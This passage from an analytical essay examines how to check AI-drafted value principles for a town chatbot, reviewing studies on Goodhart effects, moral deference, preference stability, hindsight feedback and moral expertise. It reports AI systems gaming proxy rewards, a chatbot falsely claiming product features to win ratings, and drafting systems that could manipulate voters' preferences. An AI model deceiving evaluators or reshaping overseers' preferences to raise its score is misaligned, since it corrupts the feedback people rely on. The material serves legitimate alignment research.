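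Sahoo and Shenk consider two explanations. The model may have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, since the proxy did not reward answers. Or the answer line may have been cut off, because the instructions put it at the end and responses, which were limited to 256 tokens, averaged about 250 by the later stages of training. They did not repeat the test with a higher limit, which would help separate the two explanations, and they trained only one model once. The experiment firmly shows that the reward for style pushed out something users needed, but it is weaker evidence that models learn to be evasive.

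The researchers also designed a backup score to detect answers that looked expert without being correct, but it depended mostly on length, which was also part of the proxy. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A second check tested whether case names had a plausible form. All 12 names it found in the trained model's answers passed, but a plausible form is no evidence that a case exists or that the name is right. A backup measure for draft values would have the same weakness if it responded to the same features as the ratifiers, such as length or a confident tone.

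### Good, absent and absurd reasons

Few moral questions have answers that everyone accepts, but researchers can still vary the quality of the reasons people read. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies with participants in the United Kingdom. The first two tested whether the source of the advice matters, and the third varied the quality of the reasons.

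In the first study, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice that favored either the selfish or the altruistic choice, and marked their own view on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

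In the second study, 490 people asked an AI system for help with ordinary problems. The system acted as either a good adviser, giving useful answers, or a bad one, giving ridiculous answers such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants rated the good adviser 3.44 standard deviations above the bad one. They then read advice on a dilemma they had already answered. With the good adviser, selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart. The effect was about 5 points larger with the bad adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the good adviser could have been more persuasive, but only by about 5 points.

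In the third study, 663 people answered a dilemma, read selfish advice from the AI system and answered again. One group received reasons for the advice, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group received the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third group received absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

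Across the groups given good reasons or no reasons for the advice, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 (fully selfish) to 50 (fully altruistic). This shift had a partial η² of 0.13, so it accounted for about 13 percent of the variation left after setting other effects aside. Good reasons may have had a small advantage, since the combined average implies a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none, but the difference was not significant. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the advice. Answers differed clearly between the groups given no reasons and absurd reasons (partial η² = 0.09), but the researchers had not predicted that the advice would backfire and they advise caution about that result.

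Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a justification also failed to make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive. But everyone already knew that the online buyer would pay $100 more, and the neutral restatement reminded them of it. People may instead have weighed that reason for themselves, so the additional reasons told them little they had not considered. The studies would be more decisive if the good reasons had contained important facts that participants did not know.

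The size of the effect is also uncertain outside these dilemmas. For the second study, the researchers chose dilemmas on which the advice had already moved people in the first, and the third study used only selfish advice. The researchers also measured changes in people's own answers, not whether people approved a statement of principles.

These studies did not optimize anything, so they did not measure a Goodhart gap, but they suggest how one could arise. If ratifiers reject absurd reasoning but respond about equally to good reasoning and no reasoning, a system that drafts for their approval will learn to remove absurdities but gain little from improving its reasoning further.

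Participants did notice the difference when asked about it. The three groups rated the reasons they had read very differently (η² = 0.28), and those who saw good reasons were the most likely to say they had rethought their answer. An organizer could therefore ask ratifiers to judge a draft's reasons separately from whether they approve of the draft. This might preserve information that a yes-or-no vote loses, though only until the drafting system starts optimizing for that rating too.

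### Applying the results to draft values

An organizer cannot use the formulas to work out how many drafts are safe to compare, because estimating β requires gold scores, and approval scores cannot replace them. A batch of 32 drafts, the size given earlier for the Habermas Machine, corresponds to a distance d of about 1.6 if the system simply keeps the highest-scoring one. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, that is just past the peak. If β is 0.1 instead, the peak comes at about 22,000 drafts.

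Collecting fresh ratings between rounds of drafting may help, but the reason it helps in these experiments does not fully apply to values. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with new labels and a newly trained proxy in each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. They assume that α and β stay the same, that the distances covered in each round add up, and that every new set of labels comes from the gold standard. In the town's consultation on its chatbot, new labels would come from residents, and if they still take "service partners" to mean the bus company, each round would repeat their misunderstanding.

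The design with correct answers is the easiest to adapt, because the question of what a draft permits has a correct answer. The town could compare how well residents understand unselected drafts and the most approved ones. If misunderstandings become more common as approval rises, the system is finding drafts that people like because they misread them. The town could make the same comparison using drafts with planted flaws. Neither test would show whether a principle that people understand is good.

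The gap in that remaining part could be larger or smaller than in the experiments. People can often check a factual answer against a text or a calculation, but they cannot look up how much privacy is worth giving up for convenience. If moral realism is true, errors may be harder to notice, so the gap may be larger. If an ideal-attitude theory is true, some apparent errors may be real differences in what people value, so the gap may be smaller. An error rate from legal questions or a shift in opinion about a laptop cannot show which is true of a particular set of draft values.

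## Is approval that survives longer reflection better evidence?

Suppose the town's residents vote on the chatbot principles a few minutes after reading them, and again two weeks later. The second vote has some advantages. A resident who skimmed the line about "service partners" has had time to think about who might see a question about unpaid rent. Someone who voted yes because a neighbor was watching can now vote in private, and someone who tapped the wrong button can correct the mistake. An ideal-attitude theorist would see these changes as small steps toward the conditions under which approval counts, but fewer slips and misreadings are an improvement on any account of value quality.

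However, people also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to better judgment. Some changes are noise, because the person was nearly indifferent and happened to choose differently the second time. Others come from outside influence, possibly from the AI system that wrote the draft. The second vote is better evidence than the first only if correction outweighs noise and influence, and the votes alone don't show whether it does.

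### How often verdicts change by chance

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same moral choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each choice was between two fictional patients who needed the same kidney and differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Six of the 60 choices in each session were repeats, with the order of patients and features varied to make them harder to recognize.

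The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked the patient they picked most often. Stability was about 99 percent in cases where nearly everyone agreed. They put instability on controversial cases at around 10 to 18 percent. In the four cases that clearly divided participants, average instability ranged from 10 to 14 percent.

A second vote will contradict the first more often than these figures suggest, because either vote can be the unusual one. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, and each answer is independent of the last, then:

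chance that two answers differ = 2 × s × (1 − s)

With s at 0.86, the chance that a person's two votes differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 percent. But 0.86 is an average. People varied around it with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and some never changed their answer. This variation lowers the expected share of reversals by twice the variance, 2 × 0.14², which leaves about 20 percent. On a question this hard, a fifth to a quarter of people would reverse themselves between two votes even if nothing happened in between.

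A town that finds a fifth of its residents switching sides has therefore learned very little. The net change is more informative, because random switches in the two directions should roughly cancel out. If 100 of 500 residents switch at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about 10 people, so chance will often move approval by up to 4 percentage points either way. If 10 of 50 switch, the range is about 12 points.

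Random switches do not cancel out if the town used the first vote to choose the draft. Suppose 500 residents vote on 32 equally popular drafts with this much noise. The winner's score will be about 3 points too high on average, and it will fall by about that much in the next vote even if nobody has reflected. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. To avoid mistaking this drop for second thoughts, the town can take a fresh vote after choosing the draft and measure later changes from that vote.

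Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the reversals. In the second kidney study, participants had a chance to go back when a window prompted them to confirm each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. People's answers were less stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. Asking "Are you sure?" immediately would therefore catch few reversals on a close question.

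Some of the instability may also be real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version and analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for the same person matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart, which suggests gradual drift as well as noise.

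Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons too. If a resident changes their vote and writes "I didn't realize advertisers would get this", the comment adds evidence that they were correcting a mistake.

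Kidney allocation is unfamiliar to most people, so their views on it may be unusually unsettled. But opinions about AI rules also seem to change quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) funded ten teams to collect public views on how AI should behave, and many of the teams found that opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI's summary doesn't include rates of change to compare with those in the kidney studies.

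### Judging with hindsight

The clearest evidence that later judgments can be better comes from cases where people learn the results of their choices. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot knows the features of the three products, so the customer has to ask about them. The researchers trained one version of a model on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model stood in for the human evaluators during training.

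Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Rating with hindsight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

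The first ratings did not show the difference. An evaluator who rates a conversation right away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. Simulating the outcome without using the chatbot's claims removes this influence. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

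To give residents hindsight, the town could run the chatbot for a month under the draft principles, then show them which questions it passed on and to whom before they vote again. A month may pass without any of the rare emergencies that the draft handles badly. A simulation would be cheaper, but the drafting system should not write it, since it could make the consequences look better than they are.

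The larger difficulty is that hindsight can show whether a television meets the requirement, but residents may learn that an advertiser received hundreds of questions about debt and still disagree about whether that was acceptable. Hindsight corrects their predictions, but they still judge the outcome by the values they already have.

People also have to notice that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on its advice and seemed to regret it, though part of that drop arises because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. But when users appeared to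 have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. In the few such cases the researchers describe in detail, most users still held the belief, so a later rating would probably not have revealed the problem either.

### Influence that outlasts the delay

If influence wore off within a few days, a later vote would filter it out. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that it could last longer. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgment. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5, for strictness if below 5, and for either at random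 if exactly 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and was 6.81 at follow-up. Among the 26 of them for whom it had argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversation. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change after the first day was not statistically significant.

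The researchers believe participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the chatbot.

A more serious weakness is that the chatbot nearly always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, where noise also tends to move extreme ratings when people repeat them. The average change in the neutral condition would not reveal this, because it combined high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But discussing an act for five minutes might make people more moderate whatever the chatbot argues, and a chat about pets does not control for that. Choosing the direction at random for every act would have dealt with both problems. The sample was also small and came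 from one university. The overall comparison between the two chatbots at follow-up was only just significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

A much larger experiment found very little influence under different conditions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers assigned some of them to a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or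 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people, since four in ten of those assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But lack of exposure only partly explains its weak effect. Among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was still just 0.07 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert group was also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

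Residents who discuss a draft with the AI system that wrote it are more like the people in the open conversation. They talk about one subject at length, and the system doesn't have to wait for it to come up. Velez and colleagues tested something similar in an earlier part of the study, when they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favorably to some and gave others a balanced account. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is better evidence of lasting influence than the Hong Kong study, because it involved nearly 3,000 people and the researchers assigned the two versions at random. The effect was modest, but part of it lasted longer than the town's two-week delay.

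People may also be less critical when they reflect with an AI system than with another person. *From People to Prompts* describes experiments by Tomaino (2026) in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

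Influence can also weaken a view without reversing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they increased it. If something similar happens with draft values, a resident with a sound objection could become less sure of it, and a vote that records only yes or no might not show the change.

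### A test with three kinds of reflection

An organizer can separate reflection from the drafting system's influence by deciding at random how each resident reflects. First, all residents vote on the chosen draft, say how confident they are, and answer a few questions about what it permits. The organizer then assigns them to one of three groups:

- The first group discusses the draft with the AI system that wrote it.
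- The second reads independent material about what the principles would do in particular cases, including the main objections. The drafting system has no part in writing it.
- The third group thinks about the draft alone and writes down reasons for and against it.

Everyone votes again straight afterward, two weeks later and three months later, and gives a reason for any change. Two weeks would be too short a final delay, given how long the effects of directed conversations have lasted. Nobody in these studies measured influence after three months, so that delay is a guess at what would be long enough. Residents in all three groups reflect individually, because discussion among them would bring its own pressures.

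Each group should also judge a comparison draft that the system wrote but did not select for high approval. If approval of the selected draft falls by 15 points after people read the independent material, while approval of the comparison draft falls by 3, the selection process has probably favored something people like only at first. If both fall by 15, the material may turn people against any draft. Because all the groups vote the same number of times, noise should affect them about equally, so differences between groups are more reliable than the change in any one group.

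If approval rises only among people who talked with the drafting system, the system may have persuaded them unfairly, but it may also have explained a provision that the independent material left out. Asking residents whether the conversation was helpful would not settle this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with AI models that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the models promoting the conspiracy as more informative than those arguing against it.

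Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the false beliefs. After the last vote, the organizer could similarly give the first group the independent material and the second group a fact-checked record of the system's claims. If the first group's approval then falls to the second group's level, the conversations probably left out something important. If the second group moves toward the first, the system was probably telling people something useful. If the groups still differ after seeing the same facts, the order in which people heard the arguments may have mattered, as Carlsmith feared, and the organizer has no neutral way to choose between their verdicts.

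The test needs roughly 310 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, assuming a fifth of each group switches by chance and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,250 per group. These numbers count only people who complete the study, and many will not. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stay may be more patient or more interested than other residents, and if one group loses more people than another, the comparison is no longer fully random.

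### Biases that reflection leaves in place

Even a well-run test detects only the errors that time, information or solitude can remove. Suppose the draft tells the chatbot to answer long-standing residents before newcomers when it is busy, and most of the voters have lived in the town for decades. They like the rule at first, and two weeks later they still like it and have thought of reasons for it, such as the taxes they have paid. Approval is stable in all three groups because the voters were biased before the study began and nothing in it challenges that bias. The independent material could present the newcomers' side, but only if its writers think of it, and readers may still give it little weight. Some biases persist even when experts reflect. For example, the order of questions still affected professional philosophers' answers after researchers told them to reflect.

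The earlier three-draft example shows how such a bias can make the measure fail. Approval there was 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal. Suppose reflection removes the effect of superficial appeal, so only the quality term remains. Suppose also that a fourth draft has the same low quality and high appeal as the flattering one, but its appeal comes from a bias that reflection does not change.

| Draft | Quality | First approval | Approval after reflection |
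|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Appeals to a lasting bias | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The later vote works very well against the flattering draft, because the careful draft overtakes it once reflection has removed about 6 percent of the effect of appeal. But the draft that appeals to a lasting bias ties with the flattering draft for the lead in the first vote and wins the later one. It also looks more stable than the careful draft, which loses a little approval as its own modest appeal fades. An organizer who treated stability as a sign of quality would wrongly rank it above the careful draft.

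This problem gets worse if developers optimize for the later vote. Waiting three months for each result limits how many drafts they can test directly, but they could train a model to predict delayed approval, much as the Habermas Machine predicts how participants will rank statements. The drafting system would then learn to favor appeals that last. If it also talks with residents between votes, it could also raise its score by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training objectives already reward this kind of influence. Delayed approval is therefore more useful as an occasional check on a finished draft than as a target for the system that writes it.

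Whether the residents' preference for themselves is a mistake depends on the account of value quality. A realist can call it a mistake however long the residents have reflected. On Railton's version of the ideal-attitude theory, a preference that survives full information may be part of what is good for those residents, though the newcomers' informed preferences would count equally toward what is good for the newcomers. Three months of reflection falls far short of full information, so a stable vote cannot show which preferences would survive it. To find a bias that all the ratifiers share, the town needs judges who are unlikely to share it.

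## Can experts judge values more reliably than other people?

The town might find such judges among experts from elsewhere. A data-protection lawyer, a debt counselor and a moral philosopher who live in another city have nothing to gain from a rule that favors long-standing residents. But they may have other biases, and lacking this one doesn't make them good judges of values.

### What experts may know better

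A panel could add ordinary knowledge. The lawyer can explain which companies would receive residents' questions, and the counselor may know whether people in debt stop asking for help when they fear exposure. The philosopher can point out that putting long-standing residents first conflicts with the draft's promise of equal treatment. Residents can follow this once someone explains it. They may still disagree about how much privacy to give up for faster answers, and it is much less clear that anyone is an expert on that.

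In an international survey, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, philosophers widely agreed that they are better than other people at analyzing moral problems, but were more divided on whether they are also better at judging them. Most thought they were better at both, but this is weak evidence because they were assessing their own profession.

In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) gives an argument for moral philosophers' greater reliability that doesn't depend on their own opinion. Someone facing an important moral decision usually gathers information, considers similar cases, looks for signs of bias and talks to people they respect. They expect this to help them judge the question more accurately, or the effort would be pointless. Moral philosophers do this for a living. According to Peter Singer, they also evaluate arguments better, understand moral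 concepts more clearly and know more about moral theories. Lohmar imagines an average person gaining the same time, training and criticism from colleagues, and finds it highly plausible that this person would become more reliable. If so, people who already have these advantages are probably more reliable too.

The argument is convincing for careless mistakes but weaker for disagreements that remain after careful thought, because people who start with different values can all reflect well and still disagree. Lohmar also accepts that philosophers may have biases of their own but doubts that these are strong enough to cancel out their advantages, a claim that experiments can partly test.

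### The credentials problem

Even if some people judge values better, the town has to find them. Suppose two candidates for the panel disagree about whether the chatbot may tell a debt charity about a resident's unpaid rent without asking. The town can't tell which candidate is right unless it already knows the answer, in which case it wouldn't need either of them. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. It doesn't arise for weather forecasters, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory. That makes the problem harder, since philosophers don't agree on which theory is best.

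Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople instead associate moral experts with virtue and concern for others, and give education less weight than they do for other kinds of expert. Laypeople suggested professional judges as an example, but the judges neither claimed these qualities nor believed strongly in moral expertise. Good character might make a panel harder to bribe, but it doesn't show that someone will notice what a phrase like "service partners" permits.

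One reply to the credentials problem is that people can recognize a good argument they could not have produced, much as a student can follow a proof without being able to discover it. The town could ask both candidates to explain their reasoning, and reject one whose conclusion doesn't follow or who judges two cases differently while agreeing that they are alike. But both candidates may argue well and consistently from different starting points, and then these checks don't help the town choose between them.

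Another reply is that people can judge advice by its results. If people's lives repeatedly go better after they follow someone's advice, and nothing else important has changed, the advice was probably good. Judging whether their lives went better takes only simple moral knowledge, such as that it is bad to lose one's home. This test works best for personal advice. A rule for a whole town can make some lives better while making others worse, and then people have to decide whose losses matter more, which is often what they were already arguing about.

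The town could also look for people who know the lives the rule affects. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Someone who has spent years on the town's help desk, or has been in debt, may know things about the draft's effects that no document contains. The town can easily check this experience by asking what the person has done. This experience shows that they know what a rule would do to people like them, but not that they can weigh those people's interests fairly against everyone else's.

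Each of these replies gives a reason to trust a candidate on some questions but not others. So the town would do better to choose panelists for particular jobs, such as tracing a principle's consequences or finding gaps in an argument, than to look for people who are good at values in general.

### Philosophers and irrelevant influences

Experimenters can test people's judgment without knowing the right answers. They change something that should make no difference, such as the order in which people read two cases. If the change alters experts' verdicts, their training has not protected them from this effect.

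In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) followed up their 2012 study, which had compared philosophers with other academics on three kinds of case. The first was the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing one death. The second concerned luck, such as when one drunk driver kills someone and another gets home safely. The third compared active with passive harm, such as snatching a drowning person's life preserver versus not offering them your own. The order of the cases affected both groups' judgments, and the researchers found no evidence that it affected philosophers less.

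The order also influenced which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers who first read about diverting the vehicle onto a track where it would kill one person endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who first read about pushing someone into its path.

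The 2015 study had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two trolley cases and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the vehicle was rated 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing someone or dropping them through a trapdoor, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Order changed the ratings of the other cases less, by 0.18 standard deviations for pushing and 0.31 for dropping. Order did not affect philosophers significantly less than the comparison group in any of these cases, although the study had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups in the size of the effect.

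Ethics specialists were no less influenced by the order of the cases than other philosophers. One analysis included 99 specialists. Of those who saw the case about diverting the trolley first, 26 percent gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 56 percent of those who saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The effect seemed larger among specialists, but that difference could be due to chance.

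Wording had a stronger influence than order. In one case, a disease threatens 800 people. A safe program saves exactly 200 of them, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some respondents read how many people each program would save and others how many would die, which describes the same outcomes. A second version, about a nuclear accident, worked in the same way. In the first such case they read, respondents chose the risky program this often:

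| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The odds of choosing the risky program were 7.9 times as high with the "die" wording for philosophers and 6.4 times as high for the others, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Half of the respondents were also told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the rest. Thinking longer changed their answers, since 39 percent of them gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But it did not reduce the effects of order or wording.

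### Do these experiments count against expert panels?

Although ninety-eight seconds is a long time for a survey question, Lohmar's argument concerns people who have read the literature and answered objections over months or years. But many of the philosophers had already done that. Two in five said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study, and one in five claimed expertise on it, yet neither group was less affected by the order of presentation.

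The cases are also unlike the decisions people make when drafting rules for a chatbot. They involve choices such as whether to sacrifice one person on a footbridge to save five on a track, and habits of judgment that work well in ordinary life may fail in such artificial situations. The philosophers had also seen these cases before, so they may have been recalling a familiar debate while the comparison group was thinking about the problem for the first time.

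Some apparent biases may be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the possibility that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200 and "600 will die" could mean at least 600, which would justify choosing differently. They reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case, but answers there moved closer to an even split. Experts on this kind of problem should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

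*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested a wider range of influences by giving moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each built around a different known bias. In one, a man can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated a claim that mentioned the five he would save, and others rated one that mentioned the fisherman he would kill. This difference in wording significantly affected only laypeople. In another scenario, similar to the disease problem, the choice between "saved" and "die" wording affected both groups. Across all five scenarios, philosophers appeared less biased than laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

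Horvath and Wiegmann consider the shark case a real but limited advantage for philosophers, because nobody can predict without an experiment which biases philosophers will resist. Even that advantage is uncertain. In a discussion of the study, Wiegmann acknowledged that the effect on laypeople would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of scenarios tested, but still expected it to replicate. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that mentioning extra options that should not matter made people more favorable to pushing someone in front of a train.

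For draft values, the evidence about principles matters more than the evidence about cases, and it is mixed. The 2015 study did not reproduce the earlier finding that order affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect; 59 percent endorsed it with one order and 62 percent with the other. But it did find that reading about a push instead of a trapdoor changed philosophers' views on whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them impersonally. The town shouldn't assume that philosophers are immune to a draft's wording, but none of these studies tested whether they are better than other people at finding contradictions or foreseeing what a rule would permit.

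### Expert advice compared with AI advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared an expert's advice with an AI system's in a 2025 *Scientific Reports* study. They used problems from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the advice of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

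Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 problems from the same column but included expert raters. They gave the older GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide and did not tell raters who had written which advice. The raters were 17 experts from a group of academics and clergy, along with MBA students and people recruited online. Across all the groups, the average usefulness ratings for GPT-4's and Appiah's advice differed by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, well within the margin of error.

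Some raters instead chose between the two pieces of advice. People recruited online preferred the AI advice about 60 percent of the time, and MBA students 51 percent. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), an earlier account of the same data, reports that eleven experts preferred it in 61 of 110 choices (55 percent). With so few experts, the true rate at which experts prefer the AI advice could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, so the result doesn't show that experts find the two equally good.

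Lay ratings cannot settle which adviser was better, because they only record which advice the raters endorse. The raters may recognize some good advice that they could not have written, but their judgment is in doubt on the hardest questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. If the raters share a prejudice, they will give high ratings to advice that agrees with it, whoever wrote it.

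Ratings of advice also depend on more than its content. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 laypeople, 53.7 percent of choices favored the AI advice when its source was hidden, and 46.8 percent when a label revealed it. The texts were identical, so the label caused the difference. Writing style is harder to separate from substance. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes that preference to style.

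Advice that people rate highly can also contain systematic errors. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maximilian Maier describes experiments in which language models were more biased than people toward doing nothing. The models also favored one of the answers "yes" and "no" over the other, which people did not do. Maier warns that higher ratings for AI advice do not mean the advice is sounder. A reader who sees one answer at a time would be unlikely to notice either bias.

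### Expert rubrics instead of verdicts

Experts can list what any good answer to a disputed question should consider, without ruling on the question themselves. *MoReBench* (2025) uses this method to evaluate AI models. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, such as whether the response identifies everyone affected. The expert weights each criterion from −3 for a critically harmful feature to +3 for a critically important one, and another expert reviews the list.

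Reasoning can be scored without deciding which conclusion is right. For 30 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, experts wrote each rubric according to one of five moral theories. A panel could use the same approach to tell the town what a utilitarian or a Kantian should say about the draft, without the town first having to choose between the two theories.

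The researchers also had two experts independently judge whether responses met each criterion, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that they agreed on 87.5 percent of judgments. This is good reliability, but it measures only how consistently experts apply a finished list. Two philosophers could agree that a response mentions privacy but disagree about whether privacy belongs on the list or deserves a weight of 3. The review by another expert doesn't measure that disagreement, because the reviewer edits an existing list instead of writing one independently.

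Zhu and Lazar (2026) show in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* how much the wording of the criteria affects scores. The rubric-writing instructions called for criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. An AI model checked 11,450 criteria against that instruction and proposed changes, which a second model reviewed. The revision changed 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 AI models from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100 for the same responses.

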